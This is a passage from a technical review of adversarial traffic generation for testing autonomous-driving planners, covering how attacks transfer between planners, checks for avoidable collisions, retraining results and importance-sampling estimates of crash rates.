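Xie and colleagues give no baseline for the neural planners, so the retained gain can't be calculated for them. The next table instead compares attacks on the same target to show whether training on a neural planner makes an attack on another neural planner more successful than training on the rule-based planner does.

| Method | SimNet's collision rate, attack trained on rule-based planner | SimNet's rate, attack trained on TrafficSim | TrafficSim's rate, attack trained on rule-based planner | TrafficSim's rate, attack trained on SimNet |
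|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | 20.89% | 33.33% | 20.89% | 31.69% |
| STRIVE | 18.54% | 19.48% | 16.43% | 15.49% |
| Adv-RL | 22.30% | 27.93% | 20.66% | 23.24% |
| AdvDiffuser | 19.01% | 17.37% | 17.14% | 15.49% |

AdvSim gains the most, 11 to 12 points, while Adv-RL gains 5.6 points on SimNet and 2.6 on TrafficSim. The source makes little difference for STRIVE and AdvDiffuser. The difference between the pairs may arise because AdvSim and Adv-RL control cars directly, while STRIVE and AdvDiffuser can only choose among movements typical of ordinary traffic. That restriction makes it harder to exploit the behavior of one particular planner, and probably also makes the attacks less damaging. Reacting to the target doesn't explain the pattern, since each pair contains one reactive method and one search method.

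Xie and colleagues suggest that an attack works best when the attacker and the planner have similar structures, because the attacker then predicts the planner's movements more accurately. Adv-RL's network resembles SimNet's, and its highest collision rate, 27.93%, is against SimNet. If they are right, a high collision rate on a new target may be due more to the target's resemblance to the attacker than to a fault that many planners share.

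The background cars controlled by Adv-RL also drive badly. About 27% of them leave the road or hit something other than the tested car, compared with 17% in the recorded traffic and 15% for AdvDiffuser. Many of the recorded cases involve cars parked at the roadside. Adv-RL's higher rate suggests that some of its attacks depend on driving that a tester would reject.

### Adapting to a new target in 90 steps

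An adversary that doesn't work on a new target can train a little more. With AdvDiffuser, this takes little computation because only the small network that estimates collisions has to change. That network first trains on driving logs, with an ordinary recorded car as the target, so its starting point doesn't depend on any driving policy. It then trains against the new target. Xie and colleagues found that collision rates rose for every new target within 90 steps of interaction.

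This is useful to a tester who can run the target many times. It is weaker evidence that planners share faults, because the adversary has trained on the target for 90 steps and may have found a new fault. The tester would have to train a fresh adversary for the same 90 steps and compare the two to show that the earlier training helped, and would also have to compare the crashes to show that the fault is the same.

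Another remedy is to train the adversary against several policies from the start, so that it can't rely on how any one of them behaves. Guo and colleagues did this with the adversary that slows down, cruises or speeds up, picking a driving policy at random for each training episode. They tested it at a junction without traffic lights against a rule-based policy and two learned ones, one of which has a memory of earlier observations.

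The adversary's aggression can be set from 1 to 5. It loses a point of reward for a collision at levels 1 and 2, and gains a point for one from level 3 upwards. At level 3, it caused collisions in 28% of runs with the rule-based policy, 44% with the learned policy without memory and 32% with the learned policy with memory. At level 4, the rates were between 96% and 100%. At level 5, the adversary nearly stops in the tested car's path.

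These results show that one adversary can defeat three policies, but it was probably trained against all three. Testing transfer would mean training it against two and trying it on the third. In a separate experiment at level 3, an adversary of the same design caused collisions in 96% of runs with the learned policy without memory, more than twice the 44% reported here. If that adversary was trained against this policy alone, specialisation could explain the difference, but Guo and colleagues neither explain it nor describe the two training runs separately.

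### Counting only the collisions that a careful driver would avoid

A high collision rate may also mean that the adversary left the target no way to avoid a collision. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* addresses this with CARS, a method that checks every collision against a model of a careful driver.

CARS first selects the car that should attack. Ten times a second, a classifier scores each surrounding car from 13 measurements, such as its distance, closing speed and time to collision. The car with the highest score becomes the adversary. Another car takes over only if it has the highest score for five steps in a row, which happens in 12% to 16% of runs. On scenes set aside for validation, the classifier ranked the labelled adversary first in 83.0% of cases and among the top three in 97.8%.

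A diffusion model then plans the adversary's next two seconds from the map and the recent movements of the tested car and its neighbours. The model learns first from recorded driving and then in closed-loop simulation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The adversary receives rewards for approaching the tested car from ahead or behind, closing in sideways and hitting it, and a small penalty for every step. None of these rewards depends on whether the collision was avoidable.

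That check comes afterwards. The program keeps the adversary's path fixed, removes the tested policy and lets a careful-driver model control the car's speed along the route that the tested car took. Write $T$ for the adversary's path, $\pi$ for the tested policy and $r$ for the careful driver, with $C = 1$ if there is a collision and $C = 0$ if there isn't. The collision counts as avoidable if

$$C(\pi, T) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C(r, T) = 0$$

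The main careful driver is the fuzzy safety model in UN Regulation 157. It calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first, $p$, rises when the car would have trouble stopping if the vehicle ahead braked hard. The second, $c$, rises when a collision is imminent at the current speeds. The model then brakes with a deceleration, in m/s², of

$$b = \begin{cases} 4p & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 4 + 2c & \text{if } c > 0 \end{cases}$$

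The model starts braking after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and increases the braking gradually, so it can brake gently as a precaution or at up to 6 m/s² in an emergency. It never steers.

CARS produced 408 collisions in nuScenes scenes with the planner used in training. The fuzzy model would have avoided 362 of them (88.7%). A Japanese careful-driver model would have avoided 79.7%, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules for safe distances, 97.1%. In 73.8% of the cases, all three models would have avoided the collision, and in 2.2% none would have.

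STRIVE's results imply about 410 collisions, almost the same number as for CARS, but the fuzzy model would have avoided only 30 of them. A tester who counted collisions without checking whether they were avoidable would rate the two methods as equal.

One weakness of the check concerns reactive adversaries. If the careful driver had been in the car from the start, the adversary would have seen the car brake and might have changed its path. Calling a collision avoidable therefore means only that a careful driver would have escaped the path the adversary took. The same driver might still crash if the adversary could react.

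The published formula for the careful driver's speed also looks too generous. It takes the tested car's speed at each moment and subtracts the speed the careful driver would have lost by braking, so the braking of both is added together. If the tested car was already braking at 3 m/s² and the model brakes at 6 m/s², the simulated car slows at 9 m/s², which is above the model's limit. Some collisions may count as avoidable only because of this extra braking. The supplement describes 88.7% as a lower bound because a driver who could also steer might avoid more collisions, but that reasoning depends on the simulated car staying within its physical limits.

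### A steady share and a falling count

The CARS paper tests transfer by keeping the adversary fixed and replacing the planner. The share of avoidable collisions hardly changed, at 87.8% with one replacement and 86.0% with the other. The paper concludes that CARS doesn't depend on the planner used in training.

These figures are shares of the collisions that occurred, not collision rates. An adversary that caused 400 collisions with one planner and 10 with another could have the same share for both. The supplement gives the number of avoidable collisions for each planner, and dividing that number by the share gives the total number of collisions.

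| Setting | Avoidable collisions | Share of all collisions | All collisions, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training planner, nuScenes | 362 | 88.7% | 408 |
| Close variant of that planner, nuScenes | 158 | 87.8% | 180 |
| CTG planner, nuScenes | 271 | 86.0% | 315 |
| Chinese highways | 359 | 76.4% | 470 |
| German roundabout | 533 | 57.5% | 927 |

The supplement doesn't give the number of runs. If all three planners drove through the same nuScenes scenes, which is plausible, the adversary caused 56% fewer avoidable collisions with the close variant and 25% fewer with CTG. This would mean that the adversary had partly specialised in the planner it was trained on, or that the replacement planners drive more safely. Testing each planner without the adversary would help to separate these explanations, as would training an adversary on each replacement.

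Oddly, the close variant shows the larger fall, even though it differs from the training planner only in predicting a single bell-shaped distribution of movements instead of combining several. CTG, which was designed to simulate traffic, has a different architecture but is also a diffusion model, as is the adversary. CARS has therefore been tested against three planners from one broad family, but no rule-based planner or end-to-end policy.

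The avoidable collisions would not have been especially hard to prevent. Of the 362 with the training planner, 129 could have been avoided by gentle braking, and only 26 would have required something close to an emergency stop. The proportions were similar for the other two planners. This could point to a weakness that the three share, such as failing to slow down for a car that gradually moves into their path. The planners may also drive poorly in general, and their collision rate in ordinary traffic would help show whether they do.

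In the last two rows, the traffic changes instead of the planner. The share of avoidable collisions fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at a German roundabout. A careful driver who can only brake is a poor reference at a roundabout, where cars approach from the side on curved paths and steering would sometimes help. The fall could therefore mean that CARS produces less useful tests there, or that the fuzzy model counts some avoidable collisions as unavoidable.

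### Hostile traffic for seven planners

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, tested one learned adversary against a much wider range of planners. They started with a world model, a network that predicts how the surrounding traffic will move by choosing each car's next short movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Plan-R1, the planner they attacked in training, works the same way.

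An added label turns the world model into an adversary by setting whether a car should drive normally or attack. A selection procedure then picks one or two attackers for each scene. To measure an attacker's contribution, the program reruns the scene with that car driving normally and measures how much better Plan-R1 does. It also reruns the scene with all the attackers driving normally, so that two cars can get credit for an attack that neither could carry out alone.

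Nie and colleagues then froze the adversary and tested seven planners on difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public benchmark that scores closed-loop driving from 0 to 100. Each planner drove once with normal traffic from a learned model and once with the adversarial traffic. The normal traffic is a better baseline than recorded traffic because it reacts to the planner, as the adversarial traffic does. The table shows the overall scores and the changes in three of their components. Higher scores are better, both overall and for each component.

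| Planner | Score, normal traffic | Score, adversarial traffic | Change | Progress | Time to collision | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-R1 (source) | 75.9 | 71.7 | −4.2 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.9 |
| AWM-Planner | 77.7 | 74.5 | −3.1 | −4.5 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| PLUTO | 76.6 | 73.6 | −3.0 | −6.4 | −3.4 | −0.4 |
| PlanTF | 69.6 | 66.9 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −4.1 | +0.7 |
| Diffusion Planner | 70.8 | 68.1 | −2.7 | −3.8 | −3.8 | −1.1 |
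| IDM+MOBIL | 55.6 | 53.2 | −2.4 | −4.6 | −3.3 | −0.4 |
| PDM-Closed | 65.5 | 64.2 | −1.3 | −3.6 | −1.5 | +1.3 |

All seven planners' scores fall, and the score of Plan-R1, the source, falls most. AWM-Planner is a version of Plan-R1 that has already trained against this adversary, so it isn't an independent target. The other five lose 2.4 points on average, or 59% of what Plan-R1 loses. That percentage isn't the retained gain, because Nie and colleagues trained no adversary on any of the five. But the five are two rule-based planners and three learned ones of different designs, so the adversary's effect can't depend only on how Plan-R1 drives.

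The adversary mostly obstructs the planners. They make less progress and spend more time close to a collision, but they hardly crash more often, and two of them crash slightly less. Changes of about one point in the collision score may be within the noise that Li and colleagues found between identical runs.

Losing progress isn't necessarily a fault either, since a careful driver would also slow down when another car blocks the lane and would lose points on this benchmark. Without a careful-driver model in the same scenes, it is hard to tell how much of the 2.4 points reflects bad driving. The result is good evidence that adversaries can still obstruct a planner they weren't trained on, but it only weakly supports the claim that they can still cause avoidable crashes.

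### A reactive adversary with no source policy

An adversary can react to the tested car without being trained on a source policy. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a diffusion model that has learned ordinary driving with hand-written penalties to steer the adversary. For a cut-in, the penalty grows with the adversary's distance from the centre of the tested car's lane. For braking, it grows when the adversary gets further ahead than a planned slowdown allows. The adversary replans as the tested car responds, and can brake to close the gap before it cuts in. As with Challenger's scenes, the design doesn't involve a driving policy.

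Pal and colleagues ran two planners in 25 nuPlan scenes, with and without the adversary. They chose the scenes by hand, based on where the cars were, before testing either planner. The planners were Diffusion Planner and SSDS-DP, their own version of it with a redesigned network for combining the scene with the planned path.

| Planner | Score without adversary | Score with adversary | At-fault collisions without adversary | At-fault collisions with adversary |
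|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 80.49 | 67.29 | 4% | 23% |
| SSDS-DP | 84.65 | 53.96 | 4% | 26% |

Here the adversary does cause crashes, about equally often for both planners. The difference between 23% and 26% is less than one of the 25 scenes. SSDS-DP was the better planner without the adversary, but its overall score falls by 31 points, compared with 13 for the other planner. At least in this small test, a planner's rank in ordinary traffic seems to be a poor guide to its rank under attack.

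The two planners also fail in a similar way. Both only brake in response to the adversary and do not steer to avoid it, even when they brake too late. SSDS-DP tends to brake later and less firmly. A shared failure to steer would be a more general weakness than a badly timed reaction to one car, but the planners have similar designs and learned from the same recordings, either of which may well explain it.

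## Shared and policy-specific failures: evidence from retraining

Two policies that crash under the same attack may crash for different reasons. Retraining is another way to look for a shared weakness. Researchers find scenes that endanger policy A, work out a safe response to each, and train policy B on those scenes and responses. If B then crashes less often in a separate test, it has learned something it lacked from scenes that were hard for A.

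The improvement can go on a scale like the one for retained gain. Write $c_0$ for B's collision rate before retraining, $c_A$ for its rate after training on scenes built against A, and $c_B$ for its rate after training on scenes built against B itself. Then

$$\text{transferred improvement} = \frac{c_0 - c_A}{c_0 - c_B}$$

A high value doesn't prove that A and B share the weakness. Recorded driving contains so few close encounters that training on almost any of them may help B. A fair test therefore also trains B on dangerous scenes that weren't designed to target a particular policy. A low value doesn't rule out a shared weakness, because B may have A's weakness but learn little from the examples.

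### Building training scenes against one planner

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two of the end-to-end planners that also failed in Challenger's scenes. Its adversary is a search procedure rather than a learned agent. The search uses gradients, which measure how small changes in the attacker's steering or speed would affect the danger to the tested car.

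Both planners take camera images as input, so calculating these gradients directly would require going through a video renderer at every step. Rendering one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a GPU, and one attack needs about 60 renders. Seyam and colleagues therefore attacked a surrogate model of each planner.

Each planner has a perception module, which turns images into internal features, and a planning head, which turns those features into a path. The surrogate keeps an exact, frozen copy of the planning head. In place of perception it has an adapter, a small network that receives the true positions of vehicles and lanes. Let $b$ be this description of the scene, $A_\theta$ the adapter and $f$ the frozen head, so that the surrogate plans the path $f(A_\theta(b))$. If the real planner produces features $c$ and path $\tau$ for the same scene, the adapter learns by minimising

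$$\lVert A_\theta(b) - c \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert f(A_\theta(b)) - \tau \rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the adapter's features towards the real ones, and the second does the same for the resulting path.

The attack sets one vehicle's acceleration and steering angle at every moment of the scene. A bicycle model, which simplifies a car to one front and one rear wheel, turns these commands into a path that a car could drive. The search adjusts the commands so that the attacker and the tested car reach the same point on the tested car's predicted path at the same time. Penalties keep the attacker on the road, away from other vehicles and within realistic limits. The surrogate replans several times along the way, so the search accounts for the planner's likely reaction.

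Such a search tends to find the same crash repeatedly, so the program sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by timing and angle of approach. In each cell, it keeps the attack that comes closest to the tested car. The closest attack across all cells represents that scene.

To check whether a collision is avoidable, a second search, which involves no planner, holds the attacker's path fixed and finds the path for the tested car that stays furthest from the attacker while keeping to the road and the route. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, the program discards the scene, as it did for 15% of attacks. This test is looser than the careful-driver model in UN Regulation 157, because the tested car may steer and the search uses the attacker's future path.

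Seyam and colleagues rendered 50 scenes for each planner, mixed them with ordinary driving and retrained only the planning head, using the escapes as the correct answers. The search took about 30 processor-hours per planner, and the rendering took another 70. They estimate that rendering every candidate would have taken 4,300 processor-hours.

When a surrogate predicts a collision on ordinary recordings, the real planner also plans one 60% of the time for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive. Each surrogate misses over 40% of the real planner's collisions. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 rendered attack scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of its 50, so many of the training scenes were close calls rather than failures. Seyam and colleagues don't report how often each planner crashed in the other's scenes before retraining, so their results can't be compared directly with replay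 tests.

### Each planner gains most from its own scenes

The separate test was NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the tested car on course to hit a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle. The table shows the collision rate after retraining on different sets of 50 scenes, averaged over three training runs.

| Training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 28.0% | 37.5% |
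| Recovery from a disturbed path, no adversary | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Made with Challenger's method | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scripted adversary, escape from an existing path generator | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scripted adversary, escape from Seyam and colleagues' search | not tested | 30.8% |
| Built against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Built against the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Retraining on DiffusionDrive's scenes improves SparseDrive by 12.3 points, 78% of the 15.8 points it gains from its own scenes. Retraining on SparseDrive's scenes improves DiffusionDrive by 6.7 points, only 37% of the 18.3 points it gains from its own.

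Even the 37% is weak evidence of a shared weakness. The scripted scenes place a stationary or oncoming car on the tested car's route without using any planner. They also bring DiffusionDrive to 30.8% with the same kind of escape, so aiming the attacks at SparseDrive gave DiffusionDrive no visible extra benefit.

There is no matching control for SparseDrive, but changing the escapes in the scripted scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate by 3.5 points. A similar effect on SparseDrive would lower its rate with scripted scenes from 17.9% to roughly 14.4%, slightly below the 15.7% it reached with DiffusionDrive's scenes. SparseDrive improves with every kind of extra training in the table, so more training in general probably accounts for much of its 78%.

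The evidence that some failures are specific to one planner is stronger. Each planner does better with its own set of scenes than with the other's, by 3.5 points for SparseDrive and 11.6 for DiffusionDrive. If one set were simply better training material, both planners would do best with it. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the value of targeting depends on the planner, but the same numbers would arise if targeting added about 7.6 points for either planner and DiffusionDrive's scenes added about 4 points more than SparseDrive's for both.

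For each planner, all three runs retrained on its own scenes scored better than all three retrained on the other planner's scenes. If the two sets of scenes were equally useful, this result would occur by chance one time in 20 for a given planner. The runs repeated only the retraining, not the search for scenes, so another search might produce a larger or smaller difference. The study covers only two planners and one closed-loop simulator, and each scene has one attacking vehicle and no attacking pedestrian or cyclist.

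Seyam and colleagues call the measured advantage a lower bound because the surrogate for DiffusionDrive misses nearly half of that planner's collisions. This claim assumes that the missed failures are as specific to DiffusionDrive as the ones the search found, but both planners could just as well share them.

### Detected but not avoided

The searches against DiffusionDrive found mostly cut-ins and almost no head-on attacks. Those against SparseDrive found cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars braking in front. Seyam and colleagues read the concentration on cut-ins as a weakness of DiffusionDrive. The scarcity of head-on attacks doesn't show that DiffusionDrive copes well with oncoming cars, since the original planner crashed in 57% of NeuroNCAP episodes with an oncoming vehicle and 50% of those with a vehicle from the side. The surrogate may miss head-on failures, or the rule that keeps only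 the closest attack may favour cut-ins.

The two planners have broadly similar weaknesses. Both score close to the maximum with stationary vehicles, much lower with oncoming ones and lowest with vehicles from the side. Each planner also detected the vehicle it hit in about 96% of its collisions. Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's perception found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. With thresholds between 30% and 70%, the figure stayed at 89% or higher.

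In their counts for DiffusionDrive, the planner also detected the other vehicle in 92% of the episodes that ended without a collision, so detection rates hardly differ between episodes with and without a collision. The collisions must therefore result mostly from how the planner uses the information. It could still be failing to predict where the vehicle is going, since detecting a vehicle in an image doesn't require predicting its motion.

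### Training in one renderer and testing in another

Seyam and colleagues trained their planners on generated video and tested them on reconstructions of real scenes, so the planners can't have improved merely by learning quirks of the training images. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found that one planner's gain persisted when the renderer changed, while another's almost disappeared.

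Theocharous and colleagues rebuilt ordinary nuScenes recordings as editable 3D scenes and moved one vehicle onto a collision course with the recorded car. A conventional route planner chose the vehicle's path, so the attacks don't target any particular driving policy. Each scene also has a safe response, either braking or swerving. The researchers retrained SparseDrive and UniAD, which had also failed in Challenger's scenes, on 100 of these scenes plus ordinary driving. They then ran each planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, which reconstructs scenes differently.

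| Planner | Overall collision rate | Oncoming | Stationary | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, original | 52.7% | 69.0% | 56.3% | 32.8% |
| SparseDrive, retrained | 28.2% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 14.4% |
| UniAD, original | 66.7% | 90.2% | 33.1% | 76.8% |
| UniAD, retrained | 65.2% | 94.0% | 23.1% | 78.4% |

SparseDrive's improvement may be somewhat overstated, because Theocharous and colleagues chose the training stage at which closed-loop performance peaked, and performance declined with further training.

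UniAD did learn from the scenes. In an open-loop test on 20 new ones, its rate of planned collisions three seconds ahead fell from 9.6% to 3.6%. In closed-loop driving, however, it still crashed into nearly every oncoming car. UniAD clearly lacks the skill that the scenes teach, so its small closed-loop gain doesn't mean that its weaknesses differ from SparseDrive's. Retraining can therefore mislead in a second way, because two planners may share a fault even when retraining helps only one of them.

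Theocharous and colleagues suggest that SparseDrive gained more because they gave it new evasive paths to choose from, while UniAD had to change its existing way of planning. They didn't test this explanation.

Their starting figure for SparseDrive, 52.7%, is almost twice the 28.0% that Seyam and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. The type of failure also differs. SparseDrive hits stationary vehicles in 56.3% of their runs, but scores 4.9 out of 5 with stationary vehicles in Seyam and colleagues' study. The two groups must have run the planner or the benchmark differently, so the improvements can be compared only within each study.

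### Training against one adversary and facing others

Retraining can also test whether a policy trained against one adversary copes better with a different one. If it doesn't, it has probably learned to counter the first adversary's specific behaviour. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2023) argued in *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* that cars that attack directly are poorly suited to training in dense traffic, because they disturb the learner too strongly and stop behaving like traffic. They proposed misleading the surrounding cars about how selfish or cooperative the others are, so that the danger comes from misunderstandings.

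*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports more favourable results for direct attacks. Its method, ADV-0, alternates between training an adversary and training a driving policy. A model of ordinary traffic proposes several paths for the attacking car, and a quick calculation uses the driving policy's recent runs to estimate how much each path would reduce the policy's reward. ADV-0 favours the paths with the largest estimated reductions and trains the traffic model to propose more like them. The adversary chooses its full path before each run, so it adapts to the policy between runs but not during one.

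The experiments ran scenes from Waymo's public driving data in MetaDrive, a simple simulator. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier method that picks paths likely to cause a collision. None of the policies in the table trained against SAGE.

| Policy trained in | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | Heuristic attack | SAGE |
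|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Heuristic attack | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 26.1 | 30.7 |
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 21.7 | 26.3 |

Training against any adversary helps against all the others. Training against CAT lowers the crash rate against ADV-0 by 4.2 points, about half the 8.5-point reduction from training against ADV-0 itself. Training against ADV-0 also prepares policies for CAT better than training against CAT does. The policies seem to have learned to handle close encounters in general. The paper concludes that policies trained with the older methods often do well against their own adversary and worse against new ones, but these averages show little sign of that.

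Learned planners show the same pattern. ADV-0 retrained PlanTF and SMART, and their crash rates against its own adversary fell by 12.7 and 12.0 percentage points. The reductions against the three other adversaries were 77% to 100% as large. ADV-0 had no control planners that received the same amount of extra training in ordinary traffic, so some of the gain may come from the additional simulator training.

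The adversary also shows little specialisation. Six versions, each tuned against policies from a different learning algorithm, made a policy trained with PPO crash in 39% to 42% of runs. The version tuned against PPO produced the lowest rate. Every version still selected its paths using the tested policy's recent driving, so this isn't a pure test of transfer. That selection alone raised the crash rate from 12.5% to 36.3%, and the tuning added only 3 to 6 points.

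These results seem to conflict with Seyam and colleagues' experiment, where each planner gained an advantage from its own scenes, perhaps because the two experiments change different things. ADV-0's tests change the adversary while the policy stays the same, and the adversaries all start from the same kind of traffic scene. The policies also train for about a million simulation steps, which may cover most of the ways a single car can attack. With a set of 50 scenes, the choice of scenes can matter more.

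### Recorded rare events

The ADV-0 experiments also test whether a policy that crashes less against artificial adversaries handles real emergencies better. They include dangerous moments from Waymo's recordings, such as vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from a collision, sudden braking and unusual manoeuvres. The policies drove through these recorded scenes in simulation, not on the road.

When surrounding cars reacted, policies trained with ADV-0 spent 33.7% of the time in situations where they would have had to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision, compared with 44.8% after training with CAT and 69.7% after training in recorded traffic. Near misses also fell, from 89.5% with recorded traffic to 63.5% with ADV-0. The braking figure is more useful because near misses exclude collisions, so a policy could have fewer near misses by crashing more. The published results for these events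 don't include collision rates.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also derives a mathematical guarantee for real traffic. Write $J_{\text{real}}$ for the policy's expected reward there and $J_{\text{adv}}$ for its expected reward against the adversary. The bound is

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

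where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value of future reward, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $D$ measures how far the adversary has moved from ordinary traffic. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals 140. The measured $D$ after long training was 0.27, so the subtracted term is about 73 times $V_{\max}$. A guarantee that the reward is above such a low number says nothing useful, and the case for better driving in real emergencies rests on the simulations.

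### Why different policies fail in similar ways

Lack of experience with dangerous interactions is the best-supported explanation. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that these interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time, so planners that learn from recordings see very few of them. Training on 50 examples was enough to roughly halve the collision rates of two planners. In the ADV-0 experiments, policies trained only in recorded traffic did worst against every adversary.

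The same gap in experience could also produce failures that differ in detail. A planner that has never been trained on emergencies still outputs a path, which depends on its design and training. Two planners may therefore both handle cut-ins badly but fail at different distances and speeds. Training on general scenes would help both, as the scripted scenes did, while scenes aimed at one planner would help that planner most.

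The effect of shared training data is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the data. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive were both trained on nuScenes. The four systems in AdvSim also shared their training data, yet only about a fifth of an attack's effect carried over between them, so systems trained on the same data don't necessarily fail in the same way. A direct test would be to train the same design on two datasets and two designs on the same dataset.

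Similar planning heads might also contribute to shared failures. SparseDrive chooses from 18 preset types of path, and DiffusionDrive also picks the highest-scoring path from a limited set. If no candidate swerves sharply enough, neither planner can avoid a collision by swerving. Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive paths to SparseDrive's set, but without further training, its collision rate rose from 52.7% to 57.0%. The planner needs to learn when to choose a suitable path as well as have one available.

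Two planners may share far fewer weaknesses when an attack exploits the way a network processes the pixels in camera images. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) made faint patterns that lower a planner's driving score when added to every image from one camera. They built one pattern for each of four planners and tested it on the other three. One planner was a version of DiffusionDrive, and the rest were from the GTRS family. All four score a fixed set of candidate paths and pick the best, but patterns built for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa.

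Attacks transferred partially within the GTRS family. A pattern built against GTRS-DP lowered the score of GTRS-Dense by 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 30% of the drop caused by a pattern built against GTRS-Dense itself. In the reverse direction, the figure was 9%. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer to the image-processing network and preparation steps that these planners share. DiffusionDrive uses a different network and shrinks the images to a lower resolution, which changes the pattern before the network receives it. The team didn't vary these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

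An adversarial car depends less on such details than an image pattern does. When it cuts in, it takes up space on the road, and any policy driving the car behind it has to respond. Traffic attacks therefore won't necessarily transfer as poorly as image patterns do.

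## Testing an unknown vehicle with adversaries built on surrogate models

Researchers who test their own planners can run them as often as they like, and Seyam and colleagues could also copy part of each planner into its surrogate. A regulator or independent tester usually gets a finished vehicle and a small budget, and cannot see its software, so they have to build the adversary on a surrogate model, such as a standard formula for human driving or an earlier version of the vehicle.

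A poor surrogate matters more when searching for the vehicle's worst failures than when estimating its crash rate. The tester can correct a crash-rate estimate for an adversary that transfers imperfectly, but no correction can reveal a crash that the adversary never provokes.

### Weighting each crash by its natural frequency

The correction comes from importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating how often a rare event happens. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scene $x$ in ordinary traffic, and let $C(x)$ be 1 if the target crashes in that scene and 0 if it doesn't. The true crash rate is $\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,C(x)$. Instead of waiting for dangerous scenes to occur, the tester draws $n$ scenes from a distribution $q$ that favours danger and gives each crash the weight $p/q$:

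$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

If the adversary makes a scene a thousand times more common than it is in ordinary traffic, a crash in that scene counts as a thousandth of a crash. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, $q$ cancels out:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] = \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,C(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} p(x)\,C(x)$$

This equals the true crash rate if $q$ is above zero in every naturally occurring scene where the target crashes. Nothing else about the surrogate matters, so the estimate is unbiased even for a target that drives quite differently. The surrogate does affect how widely the estimate varies from one test to the next:

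$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2\,C(x)}{q(x)} - \mu^2\right)$$

An adversary built on the surrogate rarely produces scenes that the surrogate handles well, so $q$ is small for those scenes. If the target crashes in one of them, the term $p^2/q$ is large.

Suppose two types of scene, A and B, each occur with probability 0.0001. The surrogate crashes only in A, but the target crashes in both, so the target's true crash rate is 0.0002. The next table shows how many tests it takes to reduce the standard error to 30% of that rate.

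| How the tester draws scenes | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Mostly A: $q(A)=0.9$, $q(B)=0.001$ | about 2,800 |
| A and B equally: 0.45 each | one or two |
| As in ordinary traffic: 0.0001 each | about 55,500 |
| Never B: $q(B)=0$ | no number is enough |

In the first row, scene B contributes 99.9% of the sum in the variance formula. The mismatched adversary still needs only a twentieth as many tests as ordinary traffic, because it produces B ten times as often. In the last row, the estimate settles at 0.0001, half the true rate. Its standard error keeps shrinking as usual, and the tester cannot tell from the results that the estimate is wrong.

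Even in the first row, a tester who stops early can get a misleading estimate. After 500 tests, there is a 61% chance that B has not yet come up. If it hasn't, the estimate is about 0.0001, with an apparent standard error of only 1.5%. If B comes up once, that crash has 900 times the weight of a crash in A and raises the estimate to about 0.0003.

### Changing only a few manoeuvres

Real traffic has far more than two types of scene. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated a highway on which every background vehicle chooses one of 33 actions each second. If all these choices came from an altered distribution, the weights would multiply and the estimate would become useless. Most vehicles in their simulation therefore behave as in recorded traffic most of the time, and only a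 selected vehicle makes an adversarial move at a critical moment. In support, Feng and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that crashes involving one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries on American roads.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the ideal rule for choosing that move. Let $\phi(a|s)$ be the natural probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance that the action leads to a crash. The adversary should choose $a$ with probability

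$$\psi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a)\,\phi(a|s)}{\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')\,\phi(a'|s)}$$

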